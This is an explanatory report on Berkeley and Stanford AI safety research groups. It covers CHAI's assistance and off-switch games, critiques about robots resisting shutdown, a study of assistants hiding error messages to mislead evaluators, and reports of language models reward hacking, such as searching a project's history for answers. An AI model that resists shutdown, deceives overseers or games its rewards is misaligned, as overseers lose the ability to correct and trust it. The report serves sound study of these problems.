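# UC Berkeley and Stanford research groups in Bay Area AI safety

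## Which university groups are meant, and how do they work?

The University of California, Berkeley, a public university, and Stanford University, a private one, are on opposite sides of San Francisco Bay, about an hour's drive apart. Both have strong AI faculties and are close to OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Since the mid-2010s, professors at both universities have set up centers, programs and smaller research groups to work on the dangers of AI. These groups do much of the Bay Area's academic work on AI safety, while companies and independent nonprofits do most of the area's other AI safety work.

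### The main terms

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue what people intend. A chatbot that has learned to flatter its users, when its makers wanted it to help them, is an alignment failure. AI safety also covers cases where a system may be doing exactly what its user intends, such as a chatbot helping a criminal write malware. AI governance is the study and design of laws, standards and institutions for AI, such as rules on who must test a model before its release. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models.

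Researchers on the two campuses use "safety" in different senses, so any count of safety researchers at either university depends heavily on the definition used. At Berkeley the best-known group is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), under computer scientist Stuart Russell. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *About* starts from a problem of control: machines may come to outperform people across a wide range of objectives, people cannot predict the solutions such machines will find, and some of those solutions may do irreversible damage. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, an engineering center, covers a much wider field. Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) lists work on self-driving cars, aircraft, power grids, language models and fairness, and one of the affiliated professors is a psychiatrist who builds mental-health tests for chatbots. Clark Barrett, a co-director,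 wrote in a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, that existential risk is one aspect of safety the center cares about (Future of Life Institute's *Clark Barrett*).

Russell told the news site The Information in October 2026 that he regretted using the term "alignment," which he said he had first used in 2014. He said people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, a goal he considers unattainable. These remarks come from InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026).

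### How a research group runs

The basic unit of American computer science research is a group led by one professor. The professor applies for grants from government agencies, foundations and companies, and spends most of the money on doctoral students, postdocs (researchers with a doctorate who hold a temporary post) and perhaps a programmer. The university pays the professor's salary for the academic year, provides the building and awards the degrees. It also keeps a share of most grants for overhead.

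A doctorate usually takes five or six years. Students at Berkeley combine coursework with original research, according to UC Berkeley's *Computer Science* (2021). They take most of their courses at the start, then work with an adviser on a series of papers that becomes the dissertation. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* lists Adam Gleave, for example, as a doctoral student from 2017 to 2023.

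Professors admit students they are willing to advise and, in most cases, fund. Someone who wants to write a dissertation on AI safety therefore needs a professor who will take on the topic and a grant that allows it, which limits how many people can do so. A professor with ten students, each staying five or six years, graduates about two a year, so a department with three such professors working on safety would produce five or six PhDs a year.

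Fellowships make a student's topic less dependent on an adviser's grant. One program listed in Stanford HAI's *Research Programs* gives doctoral students about $29,000 a year and half their tuition for two years. The money replaces part of their pay and frees ten hours a week for their own work on data science or AI. The adviser still has to write a letter of recommendation.

Postdocs stay for less time and arrive with more independence, but they also need a willing professor. The Stanford AI Lab funds its postdoctoral fellows for two years and requires applicants to name at least two professors they want to work with. Some postdocs elsewhere stay longer. Karthika Mohan was a postdoc at CHAI from 2017 to 2021, with Russell as mentor, before becoming an assistant professor at Oregon State University.

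Assistant professors are on probation, typically for six or seven years. Colleagues and outside experts then judge their work, and the university either grants tenure or ends the appointment. It can dismiss a tenured professor only for serious cause, such as misconduct, or in a financial emergency. Tenure is meant to protect freedom to speak, so a professor who has it can call the AI industry reckless, or call fear of AI overblown, and keep the job. Tenure protects the professor's salary but does not pay for students, so a professor whose opinions drive away funders may lose the research group.

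Many people who do safety work at universities lack even that protection. Students, postdocs and research staff all work on temporary terms or on somebody's grant, and so do some leaders. Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards co-direct the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a program on threats to humanity's survival. Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford and relied on grants and gifts around 2021, when *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* recommended the program to donors. Founders Pledge, the charity that published the recommendation and advises philanthropists, suggested that $100,000 a year would cover part of his salary. Some staff do not work for the university at all. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, employs Russell's assistant at CHAI.

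### Labs, centers and institutes

Universities gather professors' groups into larger units, whose names are less systematic than they sound. The University of California Office of the President defines a laboratory as a unit that maintains research facilities for several departments, and a center as a small unit that furthers research in one field, sometimes as one of several within an institute. The formal version of such a body is an "organized research unit". Under UC's *Regents Policy 2307* (1993), the university's president sets up and closes these units, and each must be reviewed periodically to continue.

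In everyday usage, a lab is usually a single professor's group, like the InterACT Lab that Anca Dragan founded at Berkeley to study how robots can work with and around people. A center brings together professors from several departments around a subject and gives them some shared staff and money. An institute does the same on a larger scale and may have centers inside it. But these names aren't used consistently. The Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR), which brings together Berkeley's AI faculty, is far larger than most institutes and includes a center, CHAI.

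Professors generally belong to departments and give a center only part of their time. Stanford's provost approves faculty posts for independent labs, institutes and centers only in limited circumstances, according to the university's *Establishing and Managing Independent Laboratories, Institutes and Centers*. A center's faculty list is therefore a poor measure of its size. Of the ten professors on CHAI's list, five work at Cornell, Michigan or Princeton, and one of the Berkeley members, Emma Pierson, mainly studies inequality and healthcare. The Stanford Center for AI Safety reports more than 16 faculty affiliates, 8 postdocs and visiting scholars, and more than 30 graduate students. Many of the faculty affiliates run their own labs in robotics, statistics or medicine.

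### The groups at each university

| Group | Founded | Leader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Berkeley** | | | |
| Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR) | about 2014 | Co-directors, among them Pieter Abbeel | Umbrella for AI research across departments |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 2016 | Stuart Russell | AI systems that are provably beneficial to people |
| Individual faculty groups, such as the InterACT Lab | varies | One professor each | The professor's own research questions, some of them about safety |
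| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | 2015 | Ann Cleaveland, executive director | Future of digital security, including AI risk management |
| **Stanford** | | | |
| Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) | 2019 | James Landay | AI research, education and policy across the university |
| Center for Research on Foundation Models | 2021 | Percy Liang | Study and building of large general-purpose models |
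| Stanford Center for AI Safety | no year in its overview | Clark Barrett, Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer | Verifying and testing AI systems |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) | 2020 | Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards | Research and teaching on threats to humanity's survival |

BAIR's date is the least certain in the table because it comes from an unsigned online history, *UC Berkeley*. The same history lists about 30 faculty and 200 students in the lab's early days, and roughly 50 faculty and nearly 600 researchers by 2025. If those figures are approximately right, CHAI is a small part of Berkeley's AI research.

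The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity grew out of a Hewlett Foundation gift for work on cybersecurity policy. In November 2014 the foundation gave Berkeley, MIT and Stanford a total of $45 million, as Campus Technology's *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy* (2014) reported. The center opened in Berkeley's School of Information the following year and added an AI Security Initiative in 2019, according to a job advertisement on Mediabistro. It is one of the places at Berkeley where people work on governance, and their training is often in policy or security.

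HAI is by far the largest Stanford body, and safety is only a fraction of its work. Stanford HAI's *About* page lists three aims: faster scientific discovery, better education, and shaping AI for the good of society. The institute draws on all seven of Stanford's schools. The Stanford AI Lab joined forces with HAI in 2025, and HAI merged with Stanford Data Science in 2026. Researchers at HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models both build and study foundation models. These models, such as those behind today's chatbots, are large models that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks.

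SERI is in a different part of the university, the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), where scholars have long worked on nuclear weapons and other security questions. SERI covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The program in CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026) puts Berkeley's Russell first among the speakers for the April 2026 event.

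Several of these groups have names that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, part of Stanford's School of Engineering, is separate from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an independent nonprofit in San Francisco directed by Dan Hendrycks, who earned his doctorate at Berkeley. Stanford's center often omits "Stanford" from its name in its own documents. CAIS organized the 2023 public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, a position Stanford's center did not take. HAI (Stanford) and CHAI (Berkeley) are also easy to mix up, as are SERI, a program inside Stanford, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which is legally separate from the university whose researchers it helps.

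### What a university group could add

Frontier labs have far more computing power than any university, and nonprofits can hire safety researchers directly. University groups could still give the local cluster trained people, credibility and ties to mainstream machine learning researchers, who build and study AI without any special interest in safety. When the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) backed CHAI's launch, it hoped to establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to enter (Open Philanthropy's *UC berkeley* (2016)).

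Trained people are the easiest of these to count. A list of graduates and their employers some years later would show how many went into safety work and where, but not how many did so because of the university. A student who arrives at Berkeley already determined to work on AI safety, and leaves for a job in it, has gained skills and a degree but might have had much the same career without CHAI. Better evidence would be students who came for another subject and switched to safety, or a comparison with similar applicants who went elsewhere. Founders Pledge, which hoped SERI would create a "talent pipeline", conceded that its effects would be slow, diffuse and hard to measure. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) put Open Philanthropy's spending on a pipeline of people to fight rogue AI at nearly half a billion dollars.

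Credibility is harder to observe. Founders Pledge argued that Stanford's name would give SERI credibility, and that other leading universities might copy a successful program because administrators watch their peers. Evidence of credibility would be a change in other people's behavior, such as a legislator taking up a proposal after hearing a professor, or a skeptical colleague starting to work on the problem. Professors' concern is stronger evidence if they voiced it before funding was available, or at some personal sacrifice, than if their groups depend on that funding. Open Philanthropy has funded both CHAI and SERI, so Russell's place at the top of SERI's program is not a fully independent endorsement from a second university.

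CHAI is connected to mainstream machine learning through people who also have ties to BAIR. Abbeel is on CHAI's faculty list and co-directs BAIR, according to CITRIS, a University of California technology research center. Dragan helped found BAIR, and Mark Nitzberg is both CHAI's executive director and BAIR's head of strategic outreach. Russell, who works at Berkeley, received his doctorate from Stanford in 1986, and Liang, who works at Stanford, received his from Berkeley in 2011, according to Stanford University's *Percy Liang*. These connections make an exchange of ideas possible but don't prove that one took place. Better evidence would be joint papers, citations from researchers outside safety, or a frontier lab's use of a method that a university group developed.

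Companies can also influence university research, because professors who need company money or hope to place students at frontier labs have a reason to pick problems that companies like. The Stanford Center for AI Safety charges corporate members between $50,000 and $300,000 a year. Members who give more may ask that the extra money support a particular research area or professor, but the program's director decides where it goes. The center shares the results of member-funded research with the public.

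## What has Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI done?

For ten years, CHAI has worked mainly on the idea that a machine should try to give people what they want while staying unsure what that is. Its researchers have turned the idea into mathematical models and worked out when such a machine would or wouldn't let people switch it off. Until 2025 they had tried the idea only on very small problems, and the usual way of training chatbots leaves much of it out.

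### Founding and funding

CHAI opened in August 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. Russell's founding colleagues were Abbeel and Dragan from Berkeley's computer science faculty, Tom Griffiths from psychology, and two professors each from Cornell and Michigan. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but most of that money was already committed. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a center without substantial new funding, and knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon. Without the grant, CHAI probably would not have opened in 2016.

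The foundation wanted to draw more researchers into AI safety and establish it as part of machine learning. It also expected a center to let people already working on safety spend more time on it and do better research. It considered Russell more focused on the risks it worried about than any other mainstream academic of similar standing that it knew of.

Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation that at least one of the foundation's technical advisers considered reasonably good. The grant provided only about $1.1 million a year, so CHAI would need other donors to sustain that spending. Russell had estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

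In 2019 the foundation added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. In 2021 it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, about twice as much per year as the first grant. The three grants total $17.7 million. The renewal ends in 2026 if its five years began with the award.

The money has supported a steady output of papers. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) counted 32 publications by CHAI's student researchers in the year to April 2023, when four students also finished their doctorates. CHAI researchers and collaborators found a strategy that beats Go programs stronger than any human player. Russell called the strategy silly and said no human would fall for it. In October 2022 CHAI held its first government-funded workshop, paid for by the National Science Foundation. The 51 participants, from fields including control theory, law and health care,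 worked on a research agenda for provably safe AI.

CHAI also holds an annual workshop. The first took place on May 5–6, 2017, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. CHAI planned to invite about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to the tenth, on June 4–7, 2026, at the Asilomar conference grounds in California (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026). The call for posters covered the center's original subjects as well as language-model safety, AI governance and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model).

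### Learning what people want

Russell set out CHAI's main idea for general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In what he calls the standard model of AI, designers give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. But people often state their objectives badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example about a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

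Russell proposes three principles for designers. The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behavior, meaning any choice people make. Two critics of the book, Melanie Mitchell in The New York Times and David Leslie in Nature, doubted that a truly intelligent machine would lack the common sense to avoid a disastrous goal. Even if they are right, designers of ordinary machines still have the problem, because the vacuum robot goes wrong without being intelligent.

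The obvious tool for learning preferences from behavior is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped develop around 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, and learns to act to get a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal or nearly so. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that the person values coffee.

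That isn't enough to make the robot helpful, because a robot that adopts the person's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. The designers can fix this by giving the robot a permanent goal of maximizing the person's reward. A harder problem is that the method assumes people act as if no robot were there. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are, even though this takes longer than just making the coffee.

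Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore modeled the person and the robot as two players in a single game. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and most researchers now call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and a rule for how likely each next state is after both players act;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and a quantity θ (theta), which stands for what the human wants;
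- starting probabilities for the state and for θ, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight.

Only the human knows θ, but the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward. The best solution is the pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward. Because the players share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though neither has been programmed to do so.

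In one example from the paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A human with θ = 0.52, who slightly prefers paperclips, would make two paperclips if acting alone. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and starts with no leaning either way would conclude that θ is above 0.5, guess 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, for a total reward of 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51. The human loses 0.04 on the first move but gains 3.2 on the second.

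Finding the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computing, even though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it is easier than solving most games with private information. Because θ is the only private information, the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ, not the history of the game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a faster method and applied it to a cooking task with three ingredients, where teaching and interpretation brought higher rewards than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Real-world problems were still far out of reach, according to the paper.

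### The Off-Switch Game

Later in 2016 the same four researchers used the model to study a machine that people may want to turn off. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop them, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Russell gives the example of a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee.

In the game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action worth U to the human. U may be negative. The human knows U, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot can do one of three things:

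- Act at once, bypassing the switch. The expected value is the average of U, written E[U].
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it or presses the switch.

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as both alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

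Suppose U is +4 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the human will stop it when U is −3.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − q and a bad one with probability q, so deferring is worth 2.4 × (1 − q) − 1.2 × q = 2.4 − 3.6q. This exceeds 1.2 only when q is below 1/3. If the human errs more often than that, the robot serves them better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

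They also derived a general formula for when the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is σ² times a measure of how well the human's choices track U, minus |μ| times the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has the strongest reason to wait when it is unsure about U and the human's choices track U closely.

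A robot designed to be as unsure as possible would be of little use. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that asking the human a question doesn't reduce the payoff. In the example above, the robot would stop consulting even a perfectly rational human if each question reduced the payoff by more than 1.2.

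### What if the machine is wrong about people?

The off-switch result depends on the robot reasoning correctly from sound assumptions. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), written with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, examines what happens after a programming mistake. In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In a tenth of cases, the robot has a sign error in its reward function and calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which is either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and ignores an instruction to shut down because it expects a higher reward from continuing. The disaster happens 5% of the time and lowers the expected reward by 2.5, more than the human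 can gain even in the best case.

Carey's robot is uncertain about θ, as CHAI's theory requires. But it rates the risky action as good under every value of θ it considers, so nothing the human does can change its decision.

If engineers instead hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can ask for the safe action and press the switch when a faulty robot does something else, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. This still fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey concluded that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on something small that engineers can verify, not on the whole model of human values being right.

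In *Human Compatible*, Russell answers that the machine should give at least a tiny probability to every logically possible human preference, so that evidence could always correct it. Carey had already objected that no computer could reason over every possible world and set of values, so real systems will need shortcuts, which may contain errors. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, accepted Carey's point that a machine may resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. I think this is the most serious objection, because people need an off switch mainly for cases where the designers have made a mistake.

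A robot's wrong initial belief about what a person wants does less harm if the robot treats the person's actions as messages. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. The person can put a block at the side or on top. The shape the person wants needs the block at the side, while the other shape allows either position. Let b be the probability the robot initially assigns to the right shape. After seeing the person put a block at the side, a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning raises this probability to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 1/4, the probability rises only to 0.4, so the robot still builds the wrong shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, nothing the person can do with the block will stop this robot from building the wrong shape.

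If a robot expects the person to choose informative moves, it can tell from a block at the side which shape the person wants, because someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, where the robot could not misread it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this reasoning works in one step for a certain class of games, and confirmed it in the block-building task. It would not help Carey's robot, because no message can point to a goal that the robot has never considered.

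Another problem is that the robot has less reason to defer as it learns more. Suppose that in the off-switch example it becomes 99% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is now worth 3.93 and deferring is worth 3.96 − 3.99q, so the robot defers only if the human's error rate q is below about 0.75%. If it becomes completely sure, it has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. Critics call this the problem of "fully updated deference", because the robot's reason to defer disappears once it has learned all it can from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limitation. If the robot has other ways to learn what the human wants, it may disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

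One reply, which Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell made in 2017, is that a robot that knows what people want should sometimes overrule them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that an agent that acts on an imperfectly rational person's preferences can serve that person better than one that follows literal instructions. The reply works only if the robot's confidence is justified. If the confidence comes from an error like the one Carey described, the robot has the least reason to respect the switch when people most need it to.

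Other researchers have looked for a guarantee that does not depend on the agent being uncertain about its objective. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out Elliott Thornley's version of the goal, which is an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its aims competently. Thornley proposes giving the agent no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, so that it would have no reason to resist shutdown even if it were certain of its objective.

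*The Specification Trap* (2025) also raises a philosophical objection to the whole approach, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values have no common scale. If Berlin was right, people have no single utility function, and a machine that is unsure which function a person has is still wrongly assuming that there is one. The off-switch argument may still hold in simple cases, since it needs only a judgment that one action is better or worse than stopping, but an assistant that has to trade off many values over many years needs much more than that.

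### When the human sees less than the machine

In the original Off-Switch Game the human knows everything that the robot knows. An advanced AI system could easily know more than its users, and CHAI researchers have since studied that case. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI assistant that has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. Running the code has these values:

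| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the human says no on version 1.0, where the code would lose 1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it would gain 2, so the expected value is 1. Even though the human is perfectly rational, the best policy is to run legacy code, which comes up half the time, without asking, and to ask only about modern code. The human then knows that any question concerns modern code and says yes only on version 2.0, which raises the expected value to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

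Garber and colleagues proved that an AI system can always defer, at no loss, to a rational human who knows everything it knows. Between that case and its opposite, the effect of information is hard to predict. Telling the human more, or the AI system less, can mean that the system's best policy is to defer less often. A company therefore can't assume that informing supervisors better will, by itself, make a system defer more often. These results cover a single decision in which the system can ask the human without penalty. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studied longer interactions, in which an assistant can have a reason to tamper with what the human sees.

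A similar problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and developers train the model to score well on it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues studied what happens when the people see only part of what the AI system did. Training then favors whatever looks good to them. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, a system that learns the wrong behavior this way must show at least one of two faults: "deceptive inflation", where it leads people to overrate its work, or "overjustification", where it sacrifices real performance so that people won't underrate that work.

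The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. A person who sees no message has to guess whether the assistant skipped the installation or failed and hid the error. If the person isn't suspicious enough, the assistant learns to hide errors. In a second example, the person is too suspicious of silence, and the assistant learns to produce long logs that the person doesn't want to read.

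Lang and colleagues then gave the learning program an exact description of what the person could see and would believe. In four small tests with simulated people, ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior, while the corrected version found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback had left the right answer ambiguous. Outside a simulation, developers would also have to find out what each evaluator believes.

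### From small games to Minecraft

For years the main practical objection to assistance games was that nobody could solve a large one. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley paper whose authors include Russell and Dragan, used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human player has a plan of a house, and an assistant tries to help without seeing it. Each correct change to a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

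PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build little or nothing because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost points. Even the best of several adjusted versions built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the plan and the human's next moves, then uses a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero to choose an action based on those predictions. With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house.

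The researchers also compared it with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One had learned to predict human building moves, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. For the other, they trained that model further to imitate an expert human helper. These are the averages over 1,000 houses with a more realistic simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
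|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Human players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. With its help, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Players liked that it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them. The study did not include a full RLHF assistant, because people would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left. It therefore shows that assistance games can work on a large problem, but not whether they work better than RLHF, which chatbot developers rely on.

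In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a Berkeley team that included Russell (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studied a human and an assistant who play many rounds and have to work out a common language as they go. The team gave the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this setting. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized methods exist for many hard problems. The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, and real users won't do so exactly.

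### Do language models use these ideas?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) partly reflects CHAI's approach. Like inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward function from human choices, and Lang and colleagues note that it is a special case of an assistance problem. But it usually leaves out the features CHAI considers most important. Developers train the model to produce single responses that people rate highly, which does little to encourage it to stay uncertain about what a user wants or to ask. In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues still described assistance games as a poorly studied way to train assistants, and their use in language models as future work.

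They did sketch how it could work. One language model plays a user with a task the assistant can't see, and the two exchange messages until the user ends the conversation. Another model, which is given the task, judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would have an incentive to ask questions early, because its score depends on the final result. It would also gain less by fooling the user, since the judge scores the work against the real task. For a coding assistant, hidden tests could replace the judge.

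*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the same framework to language-model agents that decide when to ask for clarification. It describes the user's intent in ordinary language and defines the reward as the value of the finished task minus a penalty for the actions taken. Such an assistant needs a reasonably realistic model of its user to help real people, a difficulty the Minecraft researchers also encountered. Simulated players that only maximized their reward built much faster than people and predicted human moves poorly. The team got its best results by combining planning with imitation of real players, using recordings of five people over 18 building sessions.

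## What safety research do other Berkeley groups do?

CHAI's researchers mostly ask how an ideal assistant should behave, while several other Berkeley groups test existing AI systems or write guidance for the companies that build them. In electrical engineering and computer science, Jacob Steinhardt studies how trained models go wrong and how they work internally, Dawn Song measures how well AI agents find and fix security flaws, and Sanjit Seshia checks systems such as self-driving cars against precisely written rules. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity does much of the governance work.

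### When the reward is wrong

Steinhardt worked for OpenAI and Open Philanthropy before becoming a professor, and his research subjects include truthfulness and reward hacking, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure the designers chose while doing badly at what they wanted, like the vacuum robot that keeps dumping out its dirt. CHAI worked on the theory of this problem, while Steinhardt's group ran experiments to find out when it appears.

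Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward, representing what the designers wanted, and at least one flawed substitute. Some of the nine substitutes gave the right goals the wrong weights, while others measured the wrong thing, or the right thing in too few places. The researchers trained agents on the substitutes and tracked the true reward as they made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks.

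In one traffic simulation, the designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. Suppose ten cars are on a highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 11 slow to 50 miles per hour. If it stays on the ramp, the other ten drive at 60 and the average speed is 600/11, or about 55, so the reward is higher even though one driver never finishes the commute. In the study, small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp.

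| Simulation | What the designers wanted | What they rewarded | What larger networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | High average speed | Stopped cars from merging |
| Epidemic | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Health and the economy only | Imposed restrictions before the public could see a reason for them |
| Insulin | Low cost to the patient | Low health risk | Gave more insulin, which cost more than it saved |
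| Riverraid | A high game score | Surviving while shooting little | Survived longer and scored more |

The true reward fell as agents became more capable in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. Sudden falls are harder to guard against because tests on smaller agents give little warning. Checking beforehand whether the true and substitute rewards were correlated would not have helped much either, because they were in most of the simulations. The true reward did not fall in the other four cases, so a flawed reward does not always lead to reward hacking.

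Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents by comparing the agents' choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, where 50% is chance. The National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy supported Steinhardt's work on the paper, so the paper shared a funder with CHAI.

These were small agents in simulations, but researchers have since found the same behavior in leading language models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists reports by the independent evaluator METR of this behavior in OpenAI's o3 and similar behavior in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment where they could not access the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find them, for example by searching the project's history for the official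 fix.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Gui considers the behavior a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers were accessible. If so, developers could reduce it by cleaning up those environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that models with no training on a task also scored well on the visible reward while doing worse on hidden safety goals, and that further reinforcement learning did not correct this. It concludes that the problem comes from optimizing an imperfect measure with a capable model, which is closer to the 2022 paper's explanation. If that is right, cleaner training environments would help less.

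### Reading a model's "knowledge"

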